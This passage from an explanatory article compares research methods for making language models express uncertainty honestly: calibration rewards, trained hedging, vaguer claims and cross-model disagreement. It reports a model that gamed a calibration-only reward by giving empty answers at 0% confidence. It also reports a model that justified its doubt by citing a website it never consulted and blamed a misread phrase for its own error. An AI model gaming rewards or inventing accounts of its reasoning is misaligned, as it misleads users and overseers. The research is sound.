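where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one costs only 0.09.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model scores 0.09 on average by stating 30% and −0.27 by stating 90%. A model that states the true chance, p, scores p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its average score by giving that answer and stating its true chance of being right.

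The first c in the formula is essential. When the researchers took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for calibration, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. One of the two necessary paragraphs was removed from a third of the questions, and both were removed from another third, so that the model would often lack evidence. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the usual right-or-wrong reward.

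| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA | With calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Six other sets | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Six other sets | With calibration | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

Subtracting 37 points from every confidence score would have reduced the first model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA almost as much as the calibration reward did, but it would have left the ranking score at 50%. The calibration reward also raised the ranking score, even on subjects absent from the training, with little loss of accuracy.

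The average for the six other sets masks both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the calibrated model got 12% right and had an ECE of 34 points, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 30 points. Always claiming certainty would have given an error of only 9 points, so most of the 30 must be underconfidence. Although its confidence scores on that set were too low overall, they were better at picking out wrong answers than those of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, with a ranking score of 73% against 50%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the calibrated model's ranking score was 55%, barely better than chance.

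Compared with right-or-wrong training, the same training also lowered ECE on the six other sets from 48 to 20 points for OLMo 2 7B and from 29 to 17 for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy within two points. These are all small models, and larger ones may respond differently.

One variant did become less useful. Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics after showing it 500 examples of specific doubts written by DeepSeek-R1. It was better calibrated than the version trained without those examples, but it answered only 44% of questions on other subjects correctly, compared with 53% after training that scored answers only as right or wrong. It often found the right answer in its working and then submitted an unrelated number. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 50%.

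Writing out the doubts also makes replies longer. On HotpotQA, replies averaged 249 tokens with this analysis and 113 without it, compared with 92 after right-or-wrong training. Leaving out the analysis raised ECE from 3 points to 9, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Choosing words that match repeated answers

The calibration reward requires questions with known answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does without them by training a model to describe how consistently it answers. For each training question, the researchers:

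1. Draw ten answers from the model.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. (They skipped this step in practice, because nearly every answer made only one claim.)
3. Measure confidence in a claim as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge from a table based on how people interpret such phrases, which runs from "impossible" for confidence up to 10% to "certain" for confidence above 90%.
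5. Rewrite the answer to include the hedge.

The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to hedge suitably without sampling ten answers first. For the town, where 30% of the answers gave 12,847, the training text would be "It is unlikely that the population is 12,847."

In one trial, researchers trained Tülu 3 8B and two OLMo 2 models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. After training, the faithfulness score of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model's wording rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the original model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, but the researchers did not test long answers or conversation.

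A model that always sounded half sure would score about 0.75, but the trained model used the whole range of hedges. By a rough calculation, the same mix of hedges assigned to answers at random would score about 0.63, so the model must have matched many of them to its internal confidence.

Accuracy fell slightly. The table gives the share of questions that the OLMo model got right.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
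|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, usual prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| After training | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

These figures may understate the loss of usefulness. The scoring counts a reply as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" would count as right if he did direct it. On PopQA, 54% of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Low agreement among a model's answers makes a claim unreliable but doesn't rule it out, and "I don't know" would usually be more accurate and easier to understand than "impossible".

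Training for faithfulness also leaves honest mistakes alone, since the model learns to call an error certain if it always repeats it.

### Making a claim less exact

Changing the hedge in an answer leaves any unsupported digit in place. Huang and colleagues propose a method that edits the claim itself after a model has written a draft. The system splits the draft into claims, writes one vaguer version of each, and scores both versions from 0 to 1 on how well the evidence supports them. It keeps the original claim if its score passes a threshold, uses the vaguer version if only that passes, and otherwise leaves the claim out.

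Here is how it might edit three claims about the town, with made-up scores and thresholds of 0.78 for an original claim and 0.58 for a vaguer one.

| Draft claim | Score | Vaguer version | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town is a port. | 0.95 | The town is near water. | 0.97 | Keep the original |
| The population is 12,847. | 0.15 | The population is between 10,000 and 15,000. | 0.90 | Use the vaguer version |
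| Sailors founded it in 1652. | 0.10 | It dates from the 17th century. | 0.30 | Leave it out |

Huang and colleagues give 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer claim and 0 for an omitted one, and subtract 1 for an unsupported one. If the support scores in the example are right, the unedited draft averages −0.33 points per claim, the draft with both doubtful claims deleted averages 0.33, and the edited draft averages 0.53.

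The main test used GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual replies. The answers contained 11,705 claims. In the table, "tuned thresholds" are those the researchers chose using other prompts from the same set.

| Treatment of the drafts | Remaining claims with support | Detail retained | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 98.3% | 63% | 0.61 |
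| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92% | 0.90 |
| Edit with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86% | 0.85 |
| Edit with tuned thresholds | 98.7% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Edit with a perfect scorer | 100% | 94% | 0.94 |

With tuned thresholds, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 900 to 150. Deletion alone reduced it to about 130 and kept nearly as much detail. Vaguer wording added only a little because most of the unsupported claims had no support in vaguer form either. Based on the published totals, even a perfect scorer would have used the vaguer version for only about 250 claims.

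Those 250 claims also give a rough estimate of how common false precision is in long answers. They make up about 2% of all the claims and just over a quarter of the unsupported ones. The estimate depends on the one vaguer version the system wrote for each claim, and another version might have had support.

Badly chosen thresholds turn this remedy into a kind of habitual hedging. The fixed thresholds produced about 2,100 vaguer claims, compared with 260 for the tuned ones, but kept fewer than 80 additional unsupported claims out of the text. The fixed thresholds also suited other material poorly. In small tests on HotpotQA, they kept 62% of the detail in GPT-5.4's answers and 72% in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Tuning the thresholds for each model raised these figures to 90% and 95%, with about 98% and 99% of the remaining claims supported. The method therefore works on more than one model and task,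 but it may need tuning each time.

Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend reporting both the share of supported claims and the amount of detail retained, so that a system cannot score well just by saying very little.

### Finding the errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that a model makes every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of other models. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, an MIT Jameel Clinic notice about work for the ICLR 2026 conference, appears to describe the same method.

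The calculation uses a similarity score for pairs of answers, from 0 for different meanings to 1 for the same meaning:

- A model's disagreement with itself is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers.
- Its total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models.
- The difference between the two measures how far the other models depart from it beyond its own inconsistency.

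If a model always gives a town's population as 12,847, the measured disagreement among its own answers is 0. But if four other models give four different figures, total uncertainty is close to 1 and the answer looks doubtful.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of samples. Total uncertainty had a better average ranking score on every task, and its largest gain was 15 points on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers that models gave most consistently, wrong answers still differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. On SimpleQA, the ranking score rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

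Comparing answers from different models works best when a question has one correct answer that the models would phrase in much the same way. It helped less with mathematics and with questions about common misconceptions. In summarising, disagreement is a poor sign of error because many different texts are acceptable. A model that gives a correct answer the others lack will look unreliable, and models that learned the same falsehood from similar training data will agree on it, so their agreement will hide the error.

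The method does not change the answers, so any loss of usefulness comes from how a developer uses the warnings. When the method was used to withhold the most doubtful 20% of answers on HotpotQA, 69% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 66% when repeated sampling was used. On the questions about misconceptions, the figures were 73% for the method and 75% for repeated sampling. Running several models also costs more than running a single small one repeatedly if the comparison models are large.

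### Can a model just learn to sound unsure?

A model made to express doubt may learn to use hedging language without learning when it is warranted. Prompting often has this result. When asked to express uncertainty, the original OLMo model named the wrong director for the film *Two of Us*. It attributed the answer to IMDb, although it was answering from memory, and added that it could not be absolutely certain. Its faithfulness score of 0.58 suggests that such hedges had little to do with how consistently it answered.

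Xu and colleagues also asked their three models to answer in the role of an expert or a layman, still estimating confidence separately. The models stated more confidence as experts and less as laymen, though their accuracy stayed about the same.

Training on a calibration reward can improve a model's stated confidence without making its explanation for that confidence true. Damani and colleagues asked a model trained this way to name the winner of a 2018 oceanography award. It gave a wrong name with 25% confidence. This was far better than the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, which gave another wrong name with 100% confidence. But the first model justified its doubt by claiming that the awarding society's website did not list the winner, though it had not visited any website. On a problem about films that several friends had watched, it answered 71 instead of 63 and cited an ambiguous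 phrase in the question as the problem. Its actual mistake was failing to subtract the films that smaller groups had watched together.

The ranking scores are the best evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that the model learned only a doubtful tone. Such a model would score 50%, but the calibrated model scored 68% on sets it had not trained on. Its confidence also varied more between different solutions to the same question than between repeated assessments of one solution, as expected if its confidence depends on the solution.

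To test whether the written doubts contain useful information, Damani and colleagues removed the confidence scores from them and trained other models to predict from the text whether each answer was right. They compared these predictions with predictions made from working that included no doubts. Small models predicted better with the doubts, but a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well without them. The doubts therefore seem to contain useful information, though a capable model could get most of it from the rest of the working.

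The calibrated model's answers also seem to reflect when evidence is missing. In one test, the researchers took a HotpotQA question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas and removed the paragraphs that gave it. The calibrated model wrote that the text did not state his nationality and inferred from his films that he was probably French, with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards asserted that he was American.

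The calibrated model's ranking score was 80% across all such questions, some with the necessary paragraphs and some without, compared with 69% when every question had its paragraphs. The higher score is consistent with the model becoming less confident when evidence is missing, but the model trained on questions with the same kind of gap and may have learned to recognise the format. Asking it the same questions with and without the evidence, in a format it has never seen, would help to show which explanation is right.
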